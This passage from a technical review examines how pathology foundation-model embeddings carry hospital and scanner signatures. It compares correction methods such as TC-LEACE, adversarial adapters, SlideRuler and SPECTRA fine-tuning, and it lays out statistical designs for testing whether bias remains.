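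In the two-coordinate example, the biology means are ±1, cancers make up 80% of samples at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, and the average embeddings are (0.6, 3) at A and (−0.6, −3) at B. LEACE leaves only the combination b − 0.2s, which averages zero at both hospitals. Cancers average 0.4 on this combination at A and 1.6 at B. The best classifier using it detects 65% of cancers at A and 94% at B, and its overall accuracy is 71%, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses b alone. Given equal numbers of cancers from A and B, a classifier can still use the combination to identify the hospital 72% of the time.

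He and colleagues therefore developed TC-LEACE, which removes the difference between group means separately within each diagnosis. In the example, it would remove s and keep b, restoring accuracy to 84%. Fitting it requires samples labelled with both diagnosis and attribute, covering every combination of the two, so it cannot help when all the cancers come from one hospital.

The study tested the methods on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the attribute to hide. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This leakage would be easy to miss, because a classifier trained to detect the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset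 margin of LEACE's. The study concerns privacy rather than batch effects, but a hospital that is strongly correlated with a diagnosis poses the same mathematical problem.

### Training an adapter to hide the hospital

Adversarial training can also work with a frozen encoder. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) adds a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the encoder's output. One classifier predicts the disease from the transformed embedding and another predicts the hospital. Ordinarily, each classifier's error signal would train the adapter to make that classifier's task easier. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the hospital classifier's signal by −λ before it reaches the adapter, so the adapter learns to make the hospital harder to identify. Zhang set λ to 0.5 and removed the hospital classifier after training.

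The data were 20 breast cancer slides from each of four TCGA hospitals. All the patients were white women aged 60 to 79, which limits the differences between the hospitals' patients. The table shows accuracy before and after Zhang added the adapter. Guessing among four equally common hospitals would be right 25% of the time.

| Encoder | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Cancer type, before | Cancer type, after |
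|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| H-Optimus | 81% | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| UNI2-h | 79% | 19% | 92% | 92% |
| UNI | 78% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |

For Phikon-v2 and Phikon, the hospital remained easy to identify. The lower figures look like success, but Zhang does not describe training a new hospital classifier on the adapted embeddings. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on text showed why this matters: new classifiers recovered attributes that the original adversary could no longer detect. Accuracies of 18 and 19% are also a little suspicious. Always naming the hospital with the most patches would be right at least 25% of the time across the whole dataset, so a lower score may mean that the adapter had misled the classifier. (The results varied enough between test folds that chance is another possible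 explanation.)

The disease results are a weak test of whether the biology survived. Before training, Zhang discarded patches that the encoder CONCH did not confidently assign to the correct cancer type. This left 4,029 of about 40,000 patches, presumably the easiest ones. Training also required the adapter to preserve only the difference between ductal and lobular cancer, so it could have discarded other information, such as tumour grade. Zhang's later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the method maintained or improved disease classification, particularly out of domain. This is better evidence that the method is useful in practice, but it still concerns the diseases the adapter was trained on.

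*fmMAP* (Nguyen and Ho, 2026) also uses biological labels to reshape the embedding, but without an adversary. It uses supervised UMAP, which links each sample to its nearest neighbours and then rearranges the samples to keep linked ones close together. The labels weaken links between samples of different classes, so the classes move apart. Across eight encoders, the method raised the robustness index, lowered site-prediction accuracy and raised tissue-classification accuracy to more than 96%.

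The fall in site prediction is more informative than the higher index, which is expected because the method groups samples by biological class and the index rises when neighbours share a class. As with the adapter, the labels determine which biology the method is meant to keep, so someone with a different diagnostic question might have to fit it again.

### Calibrating from a single slide

Most corrections of embeddings need either a collection of samples from the new scanner or labels for the task. Hou and Huang tried to estimate the scanner's effect from the slide itself. Their method, SlideRuler, corrects one region of a slide using the other regions as controls. For each control, it finds the eight most similar regions in a bank of images from a reference scanner, ignoring the directions in which scanners are known to differ. The typical gap between the controls and their matches indicates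 how the current scanner shifts embeddings. A linear model trained on slides scanned several times uses this gap to predict the shift in the region being corrected, and SlideRuler subtracts it.

On SCORPION, the dataset of 48 rescanned slides, SlideRuler reduced the average distance between a region's embedding and its embedding on the reference scanner by 16.3 to 38.5%, depending on the encoder and on whether training had included the scanner. To find out how much the slide itself contributed, Hou and Huang replaced the controls with regions from another slide on the same scanner. Only 6.3 to 8.9% of the improvement depended on using the same slide.

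Simpler corrections often worked as well as SlideRuler. When the scanner was known, subtracting its average shift reduced the distance slightly more. Even the best correction left 52% of the distance for one encoder and 79% for the other, though some of what remains may have causes other than the scanner.

Hou and Huang acknowledge that a shorter distance does not establish that diagnoses become more consistent. They planned a grading test on prostate biopsies, but at most six training patients met the requirements, fewer than the minimum of ten they had set. In simulated data, a related version of the method reduced the share of grades that changed between scanners from 56.7% to 15.7%. They also warn that the directions they attribute to the scanner may contain some biological information.

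### Fine-tuning the encoder

Developers can change the encoder's weights instead of correcting its output. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) trained a small set of additional weights on strongly altered images. Models with these weights showed fewer signs of information about the source dataset, and the paper says only that the features may be more robust.

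*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from July 2026, reports larger changes in ten encoders. Their average score on the PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On slides from five Dutch hospitals not used in fine-tuning, the match between clusters of Phikon-v2 embeddings and the hospitals fell from an ARI of 0.46 to 0.01, while the match with diagnosis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. Before fine-tuning, the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster, so the scanner probably accounted for much of the signature in these slides.

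The original Phikon improved less. Its index on Camelyon rose from 0.01 to 0.24, so about three quarters of its informative neighbours still shared the hospital rather than the diagnosis. The paper does not describe the training procedure in detail, so other teams cannot reproduce it.

The paper also argues that correcting the embedding alone can never be enough. In a plot of H-Optimus-0 embeddings, changing the scanner seems to cause a simple shift, which subtraction should be able to undo. But fine-tuning improved the matching of rescanned tissue throughout the network, and the fine-tuned encoder reached a given level of matching about eight layers earlier than the original. This shows where the fine-tuned encoder becomes less sensitive to the scanner, but not that correcting the output would fail. Hou and Huang provide more direct evidence, because they applied such corrections and found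 that much of the distance remained.

### How SPECTRA works

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes its procedure, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA trains small matrices alongside the encoder's frozen weights (a technique called LoRA), adding less than 5% to the number of parameters. The images come from PLISM, the dataset of matching tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. SPECTRA trains on ten of the stains and five of the scanners and keeps the rest for testing.

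Each training step uses two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 tissue locations. The encoder receives a tile from the first combination and has to find the same location among the 900 tiles from the second. The loss for location i is, in simplified form,

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ].

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the tile at location i in the first combination and the tile at location j in the second, and τ is 0.07. (The full version gives different weights to candidates that seem to come from the same type of tissue, which hardly affected the robustness index for most encoders.)

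An encoder that cannot tell the candidates apart has a loss of log 900, or about 6.8. It can lower this loss only by using differences in the tissue. Recognising the source does not help, unlike in the earlier pretraining example, because all the candidates share one stain and one scanner.

Carloni and colleagues had earlier used matched scans similarly, but they trained only a small network on top of the frozen encoder, for one lung cancer task. SPECTRA changes the encoder itself and uses no diagnostic labels, so the changed encoder can be used for many tasks.

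### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table compares average PathoROB scores before and after fine-tuning. The July method did not cover Virchow or OpenMidnight 1.1.

| Encoder | Original | After SPECTRA | After the July method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | – |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
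| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | – |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

SPECTRA's gains range from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2, and most encoders end up close to 0.9. The TCGA part of the benchmark lowers the average. After SPECTRA, H-Optimus-0 scores 0.92 on Camelyon and 0.96 on Tolkach-ESCA but only 0.84 on TCGA. One possible reason is that TCGA's hospitals also differ in ways that PLISM does not vary, such as fixation. Some cancers may also look alike, which would limit the index even for an encoder that encoded no information about the hospital.

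SPECTRA used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, calculating the index every 50 steps and choosing a version of each encoder accordingly. The paper acknowledges that this biases the reported gains upwards. The bias is probably small compared with the gains, because repeated runs differed by much less than the gains did. In a separate experiment with larger batches, Phikon-v2 also still scored 0.824 after 750 steps, well past when the main runs had reached their best versions. Choosing versions this way may still favour encoders that suit PathoROB's hospitals, and only tests on hospitals outside the benchmark could show whether it does.

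### Whether a new probe would still find the hospital

A model can have a high index and still carry a readable signature, and SPECTRA's loss does not require the signature to vanish. Suppose each scanner adds a fixed vector to every embedding, at right angles to all the directions that describe tissue. This changes the similarity between a tile and each of its candidates by the same amount, which cancels out of the loss. The vector raises the loss only because SPECTRA scales all embeddings to the same length, so the part that describes tissue gets shorter. If the vector took up a fifth of the squared length and tiles from different places had unrelated tissue, the loss would be about 0.01 instead of 0.0006. Both are tiny compared with the starting value of 6.8, so training would put little pressure on the encoder to remove the vector, and a linear probe could use it to identify the scanner.

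SPECTRA also calculates the loss on the output of two small networks that its developers discard after training. These networks could learn to filter out the scanner signature while the encoder's own embedding kept it. However, the robustness index of the encoder's own embedding rose, so at least part of the change reached the encoder.

SPECTRA improved tile matching across scanners to over 99% for every encoder, including under stains and scanners it was not trained on. But this test, as noted earlier, cannot detect a fixed shift. PathoROB's index is a better test because it compares neighbours from different hospitals. It could still miss many small shifts, which, as the example with 2,000 genes showed, can together identify the source almost perfectly while hardly affecting distances.

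Neither fine-tuning paper reports training a new probe to identify the hospital or training a diagnostic classifier on deliberately confounded data. Kömen and colleagues ran both checks on stain normalisation, and it failed both. The corrections after encoding that they tested in 2026 did not eliminate diagnostic errors either. He and colleagues trained new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the erased embeddings, but the attributes they erased were not hospitals. Nguyen and Ho report that site prediction fell after their correction, but not that it reached chance.

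### Effects on other tasks

Performance on unrelated tasks mostly rose after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not erase much biology. The July paper reports a 43% improvement in overall performance, but this figure is based on the encoders' rankings, and the underlying scores changed much less. The average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, with gains for all ten encoders. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene expression rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

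SPECTRA's results are similar. Average AUROC on 38 tasks, mostly predicting mutations and immune types, rose by 0.009 to 0.038 depending on the encoder. The correlation with measured gene expression rose by 0.002 to 0.017. These gains are better evidence than the robustness index, because nobody used these tasks to choose the versions. They suggest much of what SPECTRA removed was of little use for biology.

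The average calibration error rose for four of the seven encoders, mainly because of small breast cancer datasets. The worst case was UNI2-h on a dataset with only 132 test images, where the error rose from 8.4% to 23.4%.

The clearest loss was in classifying patches from TCGA into 32 cancer types. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, macro-F1 fell for all seven encoders, by 6.6 points on average and by as much as 10.9. SPECTRA's developers give two possible explanations. Many TCGA hospitals supplied only certain cancers, so the original encoders may have scored well partly by recognising the hospital. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have erased real differences between the cancers.

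PathoROB's TCGA comparisons balance two cancers across two hospitals, so the hospital alone does not reveal the cancer. In these comparisons, fine-tuning changed nearest-neighbour accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. We would expect a larger fall if fine-tuning had badly damaged the representation of cancer types, so lost shortcuts probably explain a good part of the 6.6-point drop. But distinguishing 32 cancers requires finer detail than distinguishing two, and fine-tuning may also have removed some of that detail.

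## How to design a test that would find remaining bias

An encoder can pass a test for batch effects because it carries none, or because the test was too weak to find them. To rule out a weak test, a team has to settle most of the design before it looks at any results.

### Stating the claim

The team should first write down which of the three claims it is testing: higher average accuracy across hospitals, no hospital information in the embedding, or predictions that do not depend on the hospital. Each claim needs a different split of the data. To measure accuracy at new hospitals, the team must keep some hospitals out of training. To find out whether the embedding identifies the hospital, the team must include the same hospitals in the training and test sets, but with different patients, because a probe can only predict hospitals that were in its training data.

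A team making a claim about predictions also has to specify which classifiers it covers. Rescanned slides can test one finished classifier, but a claim about an encoder covers every classifier that might later be built on it. Some of these could be trained on badly confounded data, so the team has to create such data and train classifiers on them.

### A table with no empty cells

The next step is to include the same number of patients for every combination of diagnosis and hospital. With two diagnoses, four hospitals and 50 patients per combination, knowing the diagnosis does not help predict the hospital, and chance accuracy is exactly 25%. This balance is lost if any combination has no patients. If hospital D supplied no normal tissue, for example, a probe that recognised normal tissue could rule out D without detecting any trace of a stain or scanner.

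Real collections have many empty cells, so a large full table is often impossible. A practical substitute is many small full tables, like PathoROB's two-by-two comparisons from TCGA.

Patients can still differ between hospitals that have equal numbers of each diagnosis. Howard and colleagues compared the hospitals that supplied TCGA's breast cancers and found significant differences in every demographic characteristic they examined, as well as in hormone receptors, molecular subtype and mutations in the gene TP53. A team can match patients on the characteristics it has on record, then train a probe to predict the hospital from those records alone. The image probe must be more accurate than the records probe, not just better than chance, before the team can attribute the difference between hospitals to technical causes.

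Balancing the data means discarding patients, which leaves a mix unlike any real hospital's. Estimating how accurate a model will be in practice therefore requires a separate set with each hospital's usual patients.

### Why TCGA's site codes need care

TCGA labels each sample with a code for its source. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each code stands for one institution paired with one cancer type. The code therefore determines the cancer type, so a table of cancer types by codes has only one filled cell for each code.

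This can make an encoder look more biased than it is. Suppose a collection has five cancers with four codes each. An encoder that recognised only the cancer would let a probe pick the right code 25% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

It can also give an encoder a perfect robustness index. The index is SO/(SO + OS), where OS counts neighbours with a different cancer from the same centre. If the codes serve as centres, no such neighbours exist, so OS is always zero and every encoder with any SO neighbours scores 1, however strongly it records the hospital.

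Splitting the data by code can also put slides from one institution in both the training and test sets. TCGA's map of the sites in its pilot phase lists the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston as a source of brain, ovarian and lung tumours. Under a split by code, a model could be trained on the centre's ovarian slides and then tested on its lung slides as if they came from a new site.

The remedy is to merge the codes by institution before building the table. De Jong and colleagues selected named centres that had each supplied several of the five cancers they studied. Merging assumes that an institution handled all its tumour types the same way, which may be untrue if different departments prepared them. Some contributors are also biobanks, as Kömen and colleagues note, and may hold tissue from more than one hospital. Testing a single cancer avoids the merging, but the result then applies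 only to that cancer.

### Keeping patients and slides apart

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes three levels at which training data can leak into a pathology test set: patches from the same slide, slides from the same patient, and patients from the same institution. It cites a study in which scores rose by up to 41 percentage points when patches from one patient were in both the training and test sets, and a reanalysis of a prominent lung cancer model trained on TCGA, whose apparent performance collapsed once the two sets shared no patients. *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) reports that a number of published studies do not state whether they split by patient.

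Leakage inflates the accuracy of both hospital probes and diagnostic classifiers. As a result, the team may report a hospital signature that the embedding does not have, or miss a real weakness in a diagnostic test.

Neighbour tests have no training set, but they must exclude patches from the same slide as the query patch, as Grisi and colleagues do. Henriksen and colleagues note that foundation model features depend strongly on the individual slide, so a slide that supplies 100 patches could fill a list of 50 neighbours by itself. If patients have several slides each, excluding every patch from the same patient is safer.

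The held-out data must also stay out of every step that learns from data, including batch correction, choosing reference colours for stain normalisation and deciding when to stop training. A split can also hold out some sources of variation but not others. SPECTRA's images from held-out stains and scanners show the same tissue locations as its training images, so its high retrieval scores demonstrate transfer to new stains and scanners but not to new tissue.

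### Shuffling the site labels

As a negative control, the team shuffles the hospital labels by patient, as described earlier, and trains the same probe again.

If the table is not perfectly balanced, the team should shuffle the hospital labels only among patients with the same diagnosis. In the earlier example, where 80% of hospital A's samples and 20% of B's are cancers, the diagnosis alone identifies the hospital 80% of the time. Shuffling all the labels together breaks this link and lowers the control's accuracy to about 50%, so a real probe that used only the diagnosis would appear to detect a strong hospital signature. Shuffling within each diagnosis leaves four fifths of the cancers labelled A, so the control's accuracy stays at about 80%. The real probe's accuracy is evidence that it detects more than the diagnosis only if it exceeds that level.

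*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle on language models. Its probes predict from a model's internal state whether the model will succeed. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged.

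The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *Refit the Probe* used ten, which is enough to check that a control stays at its baseline. But even if the real probe beats all ten, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999.

### Planting a known signature

A probe that scores at chance is weak evidence that no signature remains, unless the same procedure would have detected one. The team can check this by planting a signature: it takes patients from a single hospital, alters the images of a random half, runs all the images through the encoder and trains the usual probe to tell the halves apart. The change has to be made to the images because adding a vector to the embeddings would test the probe but not the encoder.

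Repeating the test with signatures of several strengths shows the weakest one it can detect. These strengths should match differences between real laboratories. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) make such a scale possible in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* by simulating staining changes towards known, measurable targets.

In their artificial staining experiment, Howard and colleagues had a network pick out 23 target slides from 69 patients. They varied both a biological difference, the share of targets whose tumours lacked the oestrogen receptor, and a technical one, the share that carried the stain, from 0 to 100%. The network's accuracy rose steadily as the biological difference grew, but this relationship broke down as more of the targets carried the stain. Because the researchers had set both differences, they could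 compare the two effects directly.

The team can also test whether a planted signature affects predictions by adding it to cancers in the training set and to normal samples in the test set. If accuracy is lower than after training on unaltered images, the signature is the cause. The cause of a similar drop would be uncertain if the signatures came from real hospitals.

A test that detects a planted colour change may still miss a thicker section or a different fixative, so each kind of signature needs its own positive control. Some signatures are hard to simulate.

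### Comparing with an encoder trained on photographs

Running the same tests on an encoder trained on everyday photographs shows how much of a signature general visual features already carry. Grisi and colleagues used DINOv2-B as this control. On TCGA 4×4, where chance is 25%, a nearest-neighbour probe identified the centre with 57% accuracy from DINOv2-B embeddings, 79% from Phikon embeddings and 48% from CONCH embeddings. The centre was therefore easier to identify from Phikon than from general features and harder from CONCH, but accuracy was still well above chance for both.

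The control should differ from the tested encoder only in its training images. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a control with the same architecture as its pathology encoder. Phikon, CONCH and DINOv2-B each have about 86 million parameters, but H-optimus-1 has about 13 times as many, so a difference between its results and DINOv2-B's could come from size alone.

### Checking for overlap with the pretraining data

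An encoder may do well on a benchmark because its pretraining included the benchmark's slides, or others from the same collection. Midnight-12k, pretrained only on TCGA, has a median margin of 0.40 on TCGA 4×4, compared with 0.16 for the runner-up, GenBio-PathFM.

To find out whether overlap explains this lead, Grisi and colleagues compared TCGA patches with the others in a larger version of the oesophageal set, Tolkach-ESCA, which has 2,500 patches from TCGA and 13,800 from three other cohorts. For each encoder, they divided the distance to the misleading neighbours (other biology, same centre) by the distance to the correct ones (same biology, other centre). They then divided the ratio for the TCGA patches by the ratio for the others.

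| Encoder | Pretrained on TCGA | Median margin, other cohorts | Median margin, TCGA cohort | Gain in distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | only TCGA | 0.60 | 0.82 | 2.50 times |
| Phikon | only TCGA | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1.35 times |
| CONCH | no | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.24 times |
| DINOv2-B (control) | no | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.21 times |

Every encoder gained on the TCGA patches, including the control, so these patches are probably easier for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Without the control, a reader might have attributed Midnight-12k's whole factor of 2.5 to overlap. Dividing by the control's gain leaves a factor of about 2.1 for Midnight-12k but only 1.1 for Phikon. Midnight-12k also ranked first on the cohorts outside TCGA, and Grisi and colleagues conclude that overlap enlarged its lead but did not create it.

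This check requires knowing what each encoder was trained on, and some developers only partly disclose their data. Slides collected after the encoder's release are safer because they cannot have been in its pretraining data.

### How small a signature the test can rule out

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the hospital for 53% of 200 held-out patients, drawn equally from two hospitals. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 46 to 60%. This result is compatible with both guessing and a modest hospital signature. Treating "no significant difference from chance" as evidence that there is no signature would make the test easier to pass with fewer patients.

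In an equivalence test, the team must show that the signature is negligible, rather than assume it is unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the team chooses a margin, the highest probe accuracy that it would consider harmless. It claims that the signature is negligible only if the upper confidence limit on accuracy falls below this margin. Only high accuracies matter here, so a one-sided 95% limit is enough. For the 200 patients, that limit is 58.8%, so the result would pass with a margin of 60% but fail with a margin of 55%.

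The two-coordinate example can help choose the margin. The table assumes biology means of ±1, so a classifier that ignored the hospital would be 84% accurate. The middle column shows how many patients are needed for an 80% chance of passing when the embedding contains no signature. The last column shows the accuracy on reversed cases after fully confounded training, if the signature were as strong as the margin allows.

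| Margin for probe accuracy | Held-out patients needed | Diagnostic accuracy on reversed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,900 | 84% |
| 55% | about 620 | 84% |
| 60% | about 155 | 82% |
| 70% | about 40 | 74% |

In this example, a margin of 60% limits the worst loss to about two points. The same signature does more harm when the biological signal is weaker, lowering accuracy from 69% to 63% if the biology means are ±0.5. Real classifiers may also rely more on an easily available feature than the example's ideal classifier does, so a cautious team would choose a stricter margin than the table suggests.

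These numbers refer to patients, because patches from one patient are not independent samples. The lung cancer test set that Kömen and colleagues used in 2024 had roughly 75,000 patches from about 63 patients. At 90% accuracy, treating the patches as independent gives an interval of ±0.2 points. If a probe classified either all or none of each patient's patches correctly, the correct interval would be ±7 points. The actual interval lies between these two and can be estimated by resampling whole patients. Their finding holds with either interval, since chance was 20%, but an interval that is too narrow by this much could easily make an inconclusive null result look like proof of invariance.

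Repeating the training does not add more patients. The SPECTRA paper says that its spreads, from three training runs per encoder, describe variation between runs, not uncertainty about patients. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, PathoROB's confidence intervals for its probes come from 20 repetitions for each of three collections, so they should not be read as the range to expect with new patients either.

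For a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals tested, however many patients each one treats. If a new encoder beats an older one at all five hospitals in a test on new sites, that is fairly good evidence that it is better, because the chance of that result would be 1 in 32 if the two were equally good. With four hospitals, the chance would be 1 in 16.

### What site labels cannot reveal

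All of these tests need labels for the suspected factor. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot identify a confounder that nobody specified in advance, and probes, shuffled labels and balanced tables have the same limitation.

A dataset can be balanced by hospital and diagnosis and still contain a scanner bias. In a hypothetical study, two hospitals each supply 100 cancers and 100 normal samples. Both replaced the same old scanner with the same new one during the study, and at both, 80% of the cancers but only 20% of the normal samples were scanned on the old one. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, a probe for the hospital scores 50%, and a classifier trained on these data has the same error rates at both. Yet Cramér's V between scanner and diagnosis is 0.6, and the classifier may be using the scanner to predict the diagnosis. Comparing diagnoses by scanner model would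 expose the problem, but only if someone had recorded which scanner was used for each sample.

A probe that identifies a slide's hospital may be using differences in stain, scanner, fixative, section thickness or patients, and its success does not show which. Rescanning slides can isolate the effect of the scanner, and staining sections from the same block separately can help isolate the effect of the stain. Grisi and colleagues treated the centre as the only confounder and have not tested their margin on several factors at once. A team should therefore record the scanner, stain batch, fixation method and date for every slide, and repeat the tests for each factor.

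### Matching claims to tests

The table assumes that each test follows the rules for splitting by patient and that the team set its margins in advance. A test establishes a claim only if its confidence interval excludes any effect larger than the margin, so failing to refute the claim is not enough.

| Claim | Tests it must pass | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder is more accurate on average at new hospitals | Same classifier and training data for the old and new encoders; hospitals absent from training and, where known, from pretraining | Mean accuracy is no higher than with the old encoder |
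| It is more accurate at every hospital tested | The same comparison, reported separately for each hospital | Accuracy is lower at any one of them |
| Disease affects distances more than hospital does | Neighbour margins on a balanced table, without patches from the same patient | The typical margin is zero or negative, or an important group of patients has mostly negative margins |
| The embedding contains no usable hospital information | New linear and nonlinear probes on a balanced table; shuffled labels; a planted signature that the probes can detect | Any probe reliably beats the shuffled labels on new patients |
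| A correction has removed the signature and kept the biology | The same probes, trained afresh after the correction; biological tests that played no part in tuning it | A new probe identifies the hospital, or performance on the biological tests falls |
| One classifier's predictions do not depend on the scanner | Rescans of new patients' slides, comparing both classes and probabilities | Diagnoses change, or probabilities shift consistently, by more than the margin |
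| One classifier treats hospitals alike | Error rates and calibration for each diagnosis at each hospital, with patients matched on recorded characteristics | Matched patients with the same diagnosis get different results at different hospitals |
| Classifiers built on the encoder will not learn to use the hospital | Training sets with increasing correlation between hospital and diagnosis; a balanced or reversed test set | Accuracy falls as the correlation in the training data rises |
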